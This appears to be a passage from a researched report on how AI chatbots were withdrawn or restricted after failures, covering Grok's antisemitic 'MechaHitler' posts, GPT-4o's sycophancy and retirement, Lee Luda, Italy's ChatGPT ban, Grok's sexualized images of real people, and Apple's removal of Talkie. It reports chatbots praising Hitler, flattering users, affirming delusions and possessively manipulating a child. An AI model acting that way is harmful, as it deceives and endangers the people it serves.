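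On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that xAI fixed the problem after a few hours. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company said somebody had bypassed its review process to make an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, but it did not name the person. Users' screenshots exposed the fault, and xAI apparently had no published rule for when to correct such faults.

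xAI then promised three safeguards. According to Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. It also said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.

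### "MechaHitler"

Less than two months later, Grok failed far more seriously. On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". That weekend xAI instructed it to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims.

On July 8 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. When one user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok recommended camps, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of the US Congress complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

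xAI's technical statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, gives the times. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a change to the software around Grok accidentally added a set of old instructions to its prompt. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and at about 3:13 p.m. they turned off Grok's public replies. The old instructions had been active for 16 hours, which is also how long Microsoft left Tay online.

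The company traced the posts to three of the added instructions by removing parts of the text and checking whether the behavior stopped. The first was not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. The others were to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. In a hateful thread, a reply in the same tone would also be hateful and would make the next one worse, much as in Bing Chat's long sessions. Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too eager to please". GPT-4o had a similar fault, but it came from training rather than a few lines of instructions.

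Trolls provoked some of the posts, but not all. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

### Was it only the instructions?

xAI said the fault was independent of the language model behind Grok. There are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation.

xAI's list of causes left out the instruction about "politically incorrect" claims that it had deliberately added over the weekend. The instruction resembles one of the three lines that xAI did blame, and Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company removed the instruction on the day of the posts. Because both sets of instructions were in use at the same time and xAI removed both, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

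The other is Musk's own account. In a July 12 post, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but had found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning in the weights. The computer scientist Talia Ringer had suspected something similar the day after Grok's posts. She thought xAI might have been quietly testing its next model, Grok 4. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried in Click2Houston's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update* (2025), that a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids". Her guess about Grok 4 remains unconfirmed, but she and Musk both thought new instructions would not be enough. The most likely explanation is that the old instructions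 triggered the posts and the model's training made it easy for them to do so.

The safeguards promised in May did not prevent any of this. Publishing the system prompt was little help when other software could add text to it. The monitoring team, if it was working as promised, did not get public replies turned off until mid-afternoon, although staff had seen bad replies that morning. xAI also said it tested and red-teamed Grok before releasing changes, but didn't explain why those tests had missed the old instructions. A written threshold for turning off public replies would have helped, but xAI has cited no rule like this. For example, software could have turned them off automatically if one neo-Nazi phrase appeared ten times in an hour.

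*X's road from "everything app" to nothing app* (Axios, 2025) attributes the shutdown to Musk's deputies at xAI, without naming them. The company said it acted because of "increased abusive usage", though by then the posts were also causing a public outcry.

The shutdown was a feature pause, because it stopped only Grok's text replies on X. ACS's *xAI's Grok bot goes on anti-Semitic tirade* reports that Grok could still make images. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that private chat also kept running. In January 2026, xAI similarly restricted Grok's image tool on X but not in the separate app, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

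xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the threads that had set Grok off, and turned the public replies back on during the night of July 11, with an apology. They had been off for a little over three days. Meanwhile, on July 9, Musk had launched Grok 4.

By July 15 xAI had to change the prompt again. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, which has no surname, searched the internet when users asked for its surname and found the jokes about "MechaHitler". Deleting the instructions had not removed what people had since written about Grok online.

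### Why instructions are quicker to reverse

A new system prompt can quickly change a chatbot's behavior without a full update, according to Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

Training spreads what a model learns across a huge number of weights, and OpenAI could not delete just the ones responsible for sycophancy. The company had also combined several changes in one update, so it could not take out the user ratings and keep the rest. It had to either retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, and going back meant giving up whatever the update had improved.

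Instructions can be changed faster than model weights, but that only partly explains how long the two repairs took. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt within hours of deciding to act, then needed about a day to replace the weights. But xAI kept Grok's public replies off for longer than OpenAI's whole rollback took, even though the fault was supposedly in Grok's instructions. Deleting a few lines takes minutes, while finding the lines responsible and checking that nothing else is wrong can take days. OpenAI could start its rollback before it knew exactly what had gone wrong because it knew the old version was less sycophantic.

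Instructions are also easier to get wrong. One person at xAI could change what Grok told millions of people, and the company says someone did so without proper approval in February and May. But instructions have a limited effect on a model's answers. *The New York Times* tested successive versions of Grok's instructions, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion and discrimination.

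### The removal that lasted two days

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, with no transition period (Willison, 2025). An automatic switch now chose between versions of GPT-5 for them, and this broke some users' carefully built routines, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

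OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an upgrade, and it probably was safer for many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, later found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

Many users hated it when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. One wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Others canceled their subscriptions. On August 8, a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* dates the model's return for Plus and Team subscribers to August 9. By August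 12, it was back in the menu for all paying users.

Altman said OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities. He is the only person known to have announced the reversal, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had a rule for when to restore a model. Free users did not get GPT-4o back. They had no subscription to cancel, so OpenAI risked less by disappointing them.

In April, OpenAI removed an update to GPT-4o within days after users complained that the model was too flattering. It restored GPT-4o even faster in August, when users complained that the replacement was too cold. These were probably different users, so a company that follows the loudest complaints can remove a model's flattery and then bring some of it back without learning what most people want or what is good for them.

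### GPT-4o's retirement in 2026

Altman promised in August that OpenAI would consider how many people used GPT-4o when deciding how long to keep it, and would give "plenty of notice" before removing it again. In October he said in a livestream that the model was harming some users, but that paying adults would keep access for now.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

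The 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could use it, because free users could not choose it and paying users had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1 percent could have meant hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima.

The same report gives another reason that the announcement omits. People briefed on the decision said OpenAI officials had told internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harm was hard to contain. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. The plaintiffs' lawyers said their lawsuits had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI has not confirmed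 this.

It is therefore unclear whether this was an ordinary retirement or a withdrawal after failure, and it was probably some of each. Altman's earlier remark about watching usage was a loose rule, and OpenAI did cite usage when it retired the model. But he had named no figure, so the company could have applied the rule in almost any month. If safety was part of the reason, OpenAI acted more than nine months after the April complaints.

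The retirement was also only partial. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, their own tailored versions of ChatGPT. Developers could still use it through the API.

### What attachment costs

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against retiring GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and called getting rid of it "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that losing the model could drive some users to suicide. A clinical psychologist told Fortune (2026) that especially attached users might go through a kind of grief.

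The victims' group Human Line Project, by contrast, considered the retirement overdue. It had collected 300 cases of delusions that involved chatbots, most of them with GPT-4o. Together, the petitions and the cases show that by 2026 OpenAI could hurt people by either keeping or removing GPT-4o. They don't show how many people the model helped or harmed, because both come from people who sought attention for their experience.

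Much of users' attachment to GPT-4o came from the same training that caused its fault. OpenAI had trained the model on users' preferences, and people involved in the training told the *Journal* that this included millions of comparisons between slightly different answers. The resulting model affirmed people, which some found healing and others found dangerous. The users most at risk from such a model may be among those least able to give it up. By contrast, Galactica and the "create image" button that Google removed from Google Earth in July 2026 mostly harmed people who had no reason to want them back.

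Users' attachment to a withdrawn product also influences what replaces it. In October 2025, at a time of intense competition, Turley warned all employees that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's fans had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but a company trying to win back people who miss a flattering model has a reason to bring back some of the flattery.

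Some of this harm was avoidable. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study in which a researcher named Lai examined the protests and recommended planned "end-of-life" paths, such as optional access to the old model or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. OpenAI could have done something like this in August 2025 by announcing that it would retire GPT-4o in three months. Instead it removed the model without warning, then brought it back without an end date, which gave people another six months to become attached.

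When OpenAI finally set an end date for GPT-4o, it gave users 15 days' notice. Shorter notice reduces people's exposure if a model is dangerous, but OpenAI did not give that as its reason. In May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, although users had been far less attached to o3 than to GPT-4o.

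## When regulators step in: Lee Luda, ChatGPT in Italy and Grok's image tool

Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and xAI decided for themselves how to respond to each failure described so far, though often under public pressure. In March 2023 an Italian regulator left OpenAI almost no choice by forbidding it to process the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks. Two years earlier the South Korean company Scatter Lab had suspended its chatbot Lee Luda just before the country's privacy regulator opened an inquiry. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image tool in stages while authorities in several countries were blocking or investigating it.

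### A chatbot built from private messages

Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, also written "Iruda", on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. The chatbot played a 20-year-old student and made playful small talk. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* reports that it drew more than 750,000 users in about three weeks, over 80 percent of them teenagers.

The company already had a huge collection of intimate conversations from its apps Text At and Science of Love, which analyzed messages from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. A user could upload a chat with a date, for example, to learn how interested the other person seemed. The date may never have heard of the app. Science of Love had been downloaded 7.5 million times by 2020, according to Verdict.

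Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes two ways in which Scatter Lab used these messages:

1. It trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them.
2. It put 100 million messages written by women in their twenties into a response database. When a user wrote to Luda, the program picked one of these messages and sent it as the reply.

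Luda answered with sentences that real women had written to other people. Suppose a user asked what Luda was doing that evening, and the program found the stored message "Waiting for Minsu outside his office in Mapo". The answer would sound natural because a person wrote it, but it would also tell a stranger Minsu's name and where he works. Users did report replies that contained what looked like real names and addresses.

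The hateful replies can be explained in the same way. People write things to a partner that they would never publish, and choosing replies for how well they fit a conversation does not exclude offensive ones. When a user asked about lesbians, Luda replied, "I hate them, they are creepy." It called the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transportation "disgusting". Scatter Lab at first defended the chatbot, saying that it filtered certain keywords and only needed more time to learn. But a keyword filter would hardly help with these replies, because they contain no slurs, and blocking "hate" and "disgusting" would also have blocked harmless replies.

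Critics disagreed about whether to blame users or the company, as they had over Tay. Some users drew Luda into sexually explicit conversations and shared their methods online. The entrepreneur Lee Jae-woong thought Scatter Lab had invited this by modeling the chatbot on a woman of an age that often attracts harassment. Jeon Chang-bae, the chair of a Korean AI ethics association, blamed the company for launching without enough testing. The case against the company is stronger than it was with Tay, because Scatter Lab had stored Luda's replies before launch, while Tay repeated words that trolls had typed.

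### Suspended first, investigated second

Scatter Lab announced on January 11, 2021, that it was suspending Luda, 19 days after launch and within about two weeks of the first complaints. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened its inquiry on January 12 in response to media reports. The next day, civic groups called for strict punishment. According to Asia Economy, they also wanted "realistic and clear legal norms" for AI because they did not trust companies to behave ethically out of goodwill. The commission never had to decide whether to stop Luda, since Scatter Lab had already suspended it. The company is not known to have had a rule that required the suspension.

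On April 28, after about 100 days, the commission found eight violations of the privacy act. It imposed 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, which Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, breaks down into charges of 55.5 million and 47.8 million. The violations fall into three groups:

- **The two apps.** Scatter Lab had collected data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent and processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent. It had not properly informed users or obtained their clear consent. It had also failed to destroy the data of people who had left, and to destroy or set apart the data of people who had been inactive for more than a year.
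- **Luda.** It had again collected data on children under 14 without a guardian's consent, and had used the KakaoTalk messages for a purpose other than the one for which it had collected them.
- **GitHub.** From October 2019 to January 2021 it had left AI models on the code-sharing site along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

Scatter Lab treated the words "new service development" in the two apps' terms as permission to use people's messages as a chatbot's replies. The commission decided that nobody who read those words could have expected this. For other AI developers, this was the most important finding. The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said even the experts had disagreed about the case.

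The regulator penalized Scatter Lab for its use of data, although the public outcry was largely about hate speech. None of the eight violations concerned what Luda had said about lesbians, disabled people or pregnant women. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent for every message, it could have released a chatbot that made the same remarks without breaking any of these rules.

The penalty was also small, at about 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 people whose messages Scatter Lab had used. Press reports give other figures for the number of messages. Lee's article, for instance, gives 100 billion, more than ten times the commission's count.

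Some of the people affected sued for damages. In June 2025 a Seoul court awarded some plaintiffs between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, hundreds of times what the penalty came to per person.

Scatter Lab had promised in January 2021 to destroy Luda's model and database after the inquiry. This promise went much further than Microsoft's first shutdown of Tay, which left the software intact. The commission is not known to have ordered the destruction or set terms for a new version.

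Luda returned in October 2022 on Nutty, Scatter Lab's own messaging app. The new version composed its replies instead of sending stored messages, and the company had disguised personal details in the training data. It had also added software to detect abusive conversations, with warnings and restrictions for users who persisted. Composing replies makes Luda much less likely to send a stranger's private message, though language models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. It doesn't by itself prevent prejudiced replies, because a model trained on prejudiced messages can write new ones.

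### Italy stops ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) reports. On March 30, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of users in Italy.

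The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, made that decision alone under an urgent procedure. The order would have lapsed if the authority's four-member board had not confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The board confirmed it on April 8.

The order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a data protection authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Although the article does not mention chatbots or services, OpenAI could not obey the order and keep serving Italy, because ChatGPT has to process messages to answer them and accounts contain names and email addresses. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that OpenAI blocked users in Italy and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate. ChatGPT remained available almost everywhere else.

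OpenAI asked for a meeting on April 3 and got one by video two days later. On April 6 and 7 it wrote to the Garante and asked it to lift the order. The Garante set its terms on April 11, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023):

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training and what rights people had, whether or not they used ChatGPT | April 30 |
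| Let people in Italy, including non-users, object to the use of data about them that came from third parties | April 30 |
| Let them have false information about themselves corrected, or their data erased if correction was technically impossible | April 30 |
| Show users the notice before they registered, and show it to existing users on their return | April 30 |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead | April 30 |
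| Let users object to such training if it chose legitimate interest | April 30 |
| Ask everyone in Italy for their age and turn away minors | April 30 |
| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media | May 15 |
| Submit a plan for age verification that would keep out children under 13, and older minors without parental consent | May 31, with a start by September 30 |

The fifth measure concerned OpenAI's legal ground for using personal data in training. The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of a few listed grounds. A contract is a valid ground when the company needs the data to deliver what the customer signed up for, as a shop needs a delivery address. The Garante would not let OpenAI use this ground for training. A company that relies on legitimate interest, another of the grounds, has to weigh its interest against people's rights, and people can object.

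OpenAI had to meet the first seven terms before ChatGPT could return, but the campaign and the verification plan could follow later. OpenAI restored the service on April 28, two days before the deadline and 29 days after the order.

These terms were far clearer than anything Microsoft had said about bringing back Tay or Google had said about bringing back Gemini's pictures of people. Anyone in Italy could open ChatGPT and see whether the notice and the age question were there. But the terms were easy to check partly because they were mostly about notices, forms and legal grounds. The age question relied on whatever the user typed, so a 12-year-old could get in by lying. The Garante evidently knew this, since it also demanded a plan for a better age check.

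None of the nine measures dealt with the bug that had started the inquiry. The correction tool came closest to regulating ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT falsely wrote that a teacher in Bologna had been convicted of fraud, the teacher could now ask OpenAI to correct the claim or erase the data. But the Garante set no limit on how often ChatGPT could state falsehoods, and nobody gained a right to have false statements about medicine or history corrected.

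The Garante suspended its order without canceling it, so it could act again if OpenAI fell short, and it continued its inquiry. It had stopped ChatGPT in ten days, but it did not issue its final decision on whether OpenAI had broken the law until November 2024, more than a year and a half later.

This quick action left Italians without ChatGPT for four weeks, even though a new privacy notice would not make its answers any safer. Authorities in other EU countries had the same power but did not use it against ChatGPT. The GDPR permits such an order but does not specify which failures require one, so it provides no criterion for withdrawal and leaves the decision to each country's authority.

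### Grok's pictures of real people

In late December 2025, xAI gave Grok, the chatbot that had praised Hitler that July, a function for altering photos and videos on X. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that users soon began asking it to undress the people in them. The victims, mainly women and girls, had often only posted an ordinary photo. Grok replied publicly, so the altered picture could appear under the original post, where the victim's friends and colleagues would see it.

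Researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images per hour, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which put the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. Elon Musk first responded by laughing at some of the altered pictures, and he praised the growth in X's users during those weeks.

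xAI restricted the tool in two steps. On January 9, about two weeks after the launch, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This was a usage limit, and it left the fault in place for anyone who paid. Critics called it "insulting" and "not effective". It probably reduced the number of pictures, and a subscriber with a payment card on file is easier to trace than an anonymous account. Still, a woman whose picture Grok had altered was no better off because the person who asked for it had a subscription.

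On January 14 X announced two more measures. It said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" for all users, including subscribers. It promised only a geoblock on generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW. A geoblock restricts a service based on the user's apparent location, so someone in a country with no such law could still ask for these pictures. X would judge which countries had one.

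The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that, according to several reports, the editing block was not yet working. xAI also left the separate app less restricted. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that instructions for getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. The pictures show that xAI had not cleared its own site five months after promising to deal with the problem, but they do not prove that the new filters had failed, because users may have made some of them before January.

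It is unclear who at X or xAI ordered the restrictions, and neither company cited a rule that required them. Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

### Did the authorities cause the restrictions?

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5, four days before the first restriction. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok the weekend after that restriction. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on Monday, January 12. X announced the second set of restrictions after California's attorney general also opened an investigation, according to LexisNexis' *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

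The order of events suggests that official pressure helped cause the second step, though X was also under pressure from victims, lawmakers and the press. The geoblock is better evidence, because a company responding only to public disgust would have had no reason to switch off a function in some countries and not others based on their laws.

A national block is quick and simple because a government can tell internet providers to stop carrying a service without the company's consent or a finding that the company broke the law. But the blocks on Grok also cut off everyone who used it for homework or programming. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within weeks, after X gave assurances.

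Other authorities chose to investigate, and most had no result by December. Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship".

### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not Grok's app

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Pictures that Grok posted in threads on X counted as shared material, so X had to assess the risk of illegal pictures and remove them quickly. Those duties did not apply if somebody made the same picture in the separate Grok app, without a web search and without other users seeing it. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app, only whether xAI checked users' ages before showing them pornography.

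Parliament partly closed the gap by making users liable. From February 6 it was a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The law leaves open what the tool's maker must do.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. It has not fined X or asked a court to block it. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March from accounts that Ofcom controlled. X had already announced its restrictions, so the tests could show how well the restricted tool worked, but Ofcom needed X's records to establish what had gone wrong in January.

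Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this at once. On October 14 Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful material, without ruling on it. That left X's duties on illegal content and complaints about it. In *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom listed this part as open and promised another update before the end of the year.

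Ofcom defends its pace by arguing that only a fair process leads to decisions that hold up. That argument is reasonable for fines but less convincing for an interim stop, because a woman cannot get her privacy back once strangers have copied a picture of her. The Garante could issue its order with one signature, while Ofcom has to persuade a court and meet what it calls a high bar. As a result, the Garante could stop ChatGPT within days over privacy notices and the legal grounds for processing personal data, but Ofcom had no comparably quick way to stop a tool that was undressing children in photos.

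### Where the other cases stand

The European Commission opened its investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In her view, X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely connected to it. If the Commission agrees, platforms will no longer be able to leave an AI product out of their reports by treating it as separate. The Commission had not decided by December 3, 2026.

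Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, finished sooner. He examined whether the companies had "valid consent" to use people's personal information for deepfakes, according to *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation* (Karadeglija, 2026). On June 11, nearly five months after the second set of restrictions, he found that the companies had broken the country's privacy law.

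In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued in November, naming SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as the main defendant. They rely on consumer protection law (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*), arguing that Musk's companies misled the public about Grok's safety and deliberately gave it weak safeguards to attract users. They can therefore challenge the images indirectly, by comparing what the company promised with what it sold. Private plaintiffs are suing too, including three teenagers in Tennessee and people who say Grok made naked images from photos of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

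| Authority | Power it used | Timing | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's PIPC | Penalty under privacy law | After Scatter Lab suspended Luda | Closed in April 2021 |
| Italy's Garante | Temporary ban on processing data | Before OpenAI acted | Final decision in November 2024 |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | National block | Between xAI's two steps | Blocks lifted |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Contact before the first step, inquiry before the second | Open, no findings |
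| European Commission | Digital Services Act | After both steps | Undecided |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Finding under privacy law | Inquiry opened in January, finding in June | Violation found |
| Oregon and Virginia | Consumer protection suits | Ten months after both steps | In court |

SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to Clubic. That is thousands of times what Scatter Lab paid. A risk that large may give xAI a stronger reason for caution than any single investigation, but SpaceX calculated it after the harm was done.

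### Privacy law as a substitute

Data protection authorities keep appearing in these cases because nearly every AI product uses personal data. When chatbots became popular, hardly any country had a law on what a chatbot may say, but these authorities already had staff and legal powers, including the right to question the companies.

Privacy law works better as a substitute when the harmful output is about an identifiable person. Luda's remark about lesbians named nobody, so the PIPC could punish the way Scatter Lab had built the chatbot but not the remark. With ChatGPT, the Garante could act on false statements about particular people. With Grok, the harmful output was itself a misuse of data, because a sexualized picture of a real woman uses her personal information without her consent. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an inquiry on February 3. It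 is examining whether X and xAI processed data lawfully and whether they had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Examining those safeguards is very close to regulating output directly.

The same reasoning would cover the faces that Meta's Muse Image took from Instagram, but it would be of little use against Tay's praise of Hitler, Gemini's image of a female pope or an invented bomb crater in Google Earth.

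Even where privacy law applies, the question of which authority is responsible can slow enforcement. OpenAI had no EU headquarters in March 2023, so the Garante could act alone. X has one in Dublin, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission its main privacy regulator in the EU. In November 2026 the commission asked X to stop training AI models on information that an agent called Grok Bot had collected about other people, and X confirmed that it had stopped (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026)). That case, like Luda's, concerned training data rather than the image tool.

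On December 2, 2026, an EU ban on "nudification" took effect under the AI Act, which also gives authorities powers to order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not sell AI systems in the EU for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They also may not sell a general system without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The second rule matters more for Grok, because xAI can say that it never built the tool to make them. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, the measures may include safe prompt design and abuse detection.

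Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X, and she is right that a new ban does not make a slow regulator faster. But the Act places its heaviest duties on very large platforms, and many nudification apps are not part of a social network. The ban also covers the makers of those apps, whether or not anyone shares the images.

The effect of the EU ban on AI nudification tools will depend on the national authorities that enforce it. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

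## When app stores, shops and suppliers cut a product off

Many AI products depend on other companies. Apple and Google own the stores where people download apps, shops such as Amazon sell talking toys, and suppliers such as OpenAI rent language models to many app and toy makers. Any of these companies can cut a product off without the maker's consent or a regulator's order. In November 2025, OpenAI cut off the maker of Kumma, a talking teddy bear. A year later, Apple removed the companion app Talkie from its App Store. By December 4, 2026, Amazon had taken down most of its chatbot toys for children, and eBay had announced a worldwide ban on them.

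### What each company can stop

| Who acts | What stops | Copies that people already have |
|---|---|---|
| App store | New downloads from that store | Keep working while the developer's computers respond |
| Shop | New sales in that shop | Keep working |
| Model supplier | The maker's access to the model | Stop answering until the maker finds another model |

A model supplier can cut off toys already in people's homes because chatbot toys, like chatbot phone apps, get their answers over the internet. Kaspersky's *Knives, kinks, and shooters* points out that toymakers use the same general-purpose models as adults do, including ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. A toymaker that loses access to one model can rent another, which weakens the supplier's power.

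### Talkie and the reporters

Talkie lets people chat with AI characters, many of them romantic. The Shanghai company MiniMax launched it in 2023 and runs it through a Singapore subsidiary, Subsup. Talkie had about 11 million monthly users in October 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). Users can make their own characters, and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, warns that young people could come across unsuitable ones.

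The Australian broadcaster ABC and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism jointly investigated Talkie and collected accounts from parents. *苹果紧急出手，超5000万下载量的AI聊天软件，竟把12岁女孩骂哭了* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes one of these accounts. A 12-year-old girl asked a character named Max for the worst insult it knew, and it called her useless and said she would never amount to anything. When she told it she had cried, it apologized, called her beautiful and said she belonged to it. Another mother learned that her 13-year-old was acting out sexual scenes with Talkie's characters every day.

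MiniMax may have encouraged Max's possessive tone. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had published code instructing its characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". Internal documents instructed engineers to penalize chatbots that could not keep a conversation going.

凤凰网 writes that Talkie disappeared from the App Store the day after the reporters gave Apple their evidence. A tracking service that Faisal cites found it gone from all 51 national versions of the store between November 17 and 18. The reporters published about a week later. Reuters wrote on November 26 that Apple had removed the app "this week", and AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) gives the day as Wednesday, which would be November 25. November 18 was also a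 Wednesday, so the later date may be a misunderstanding.

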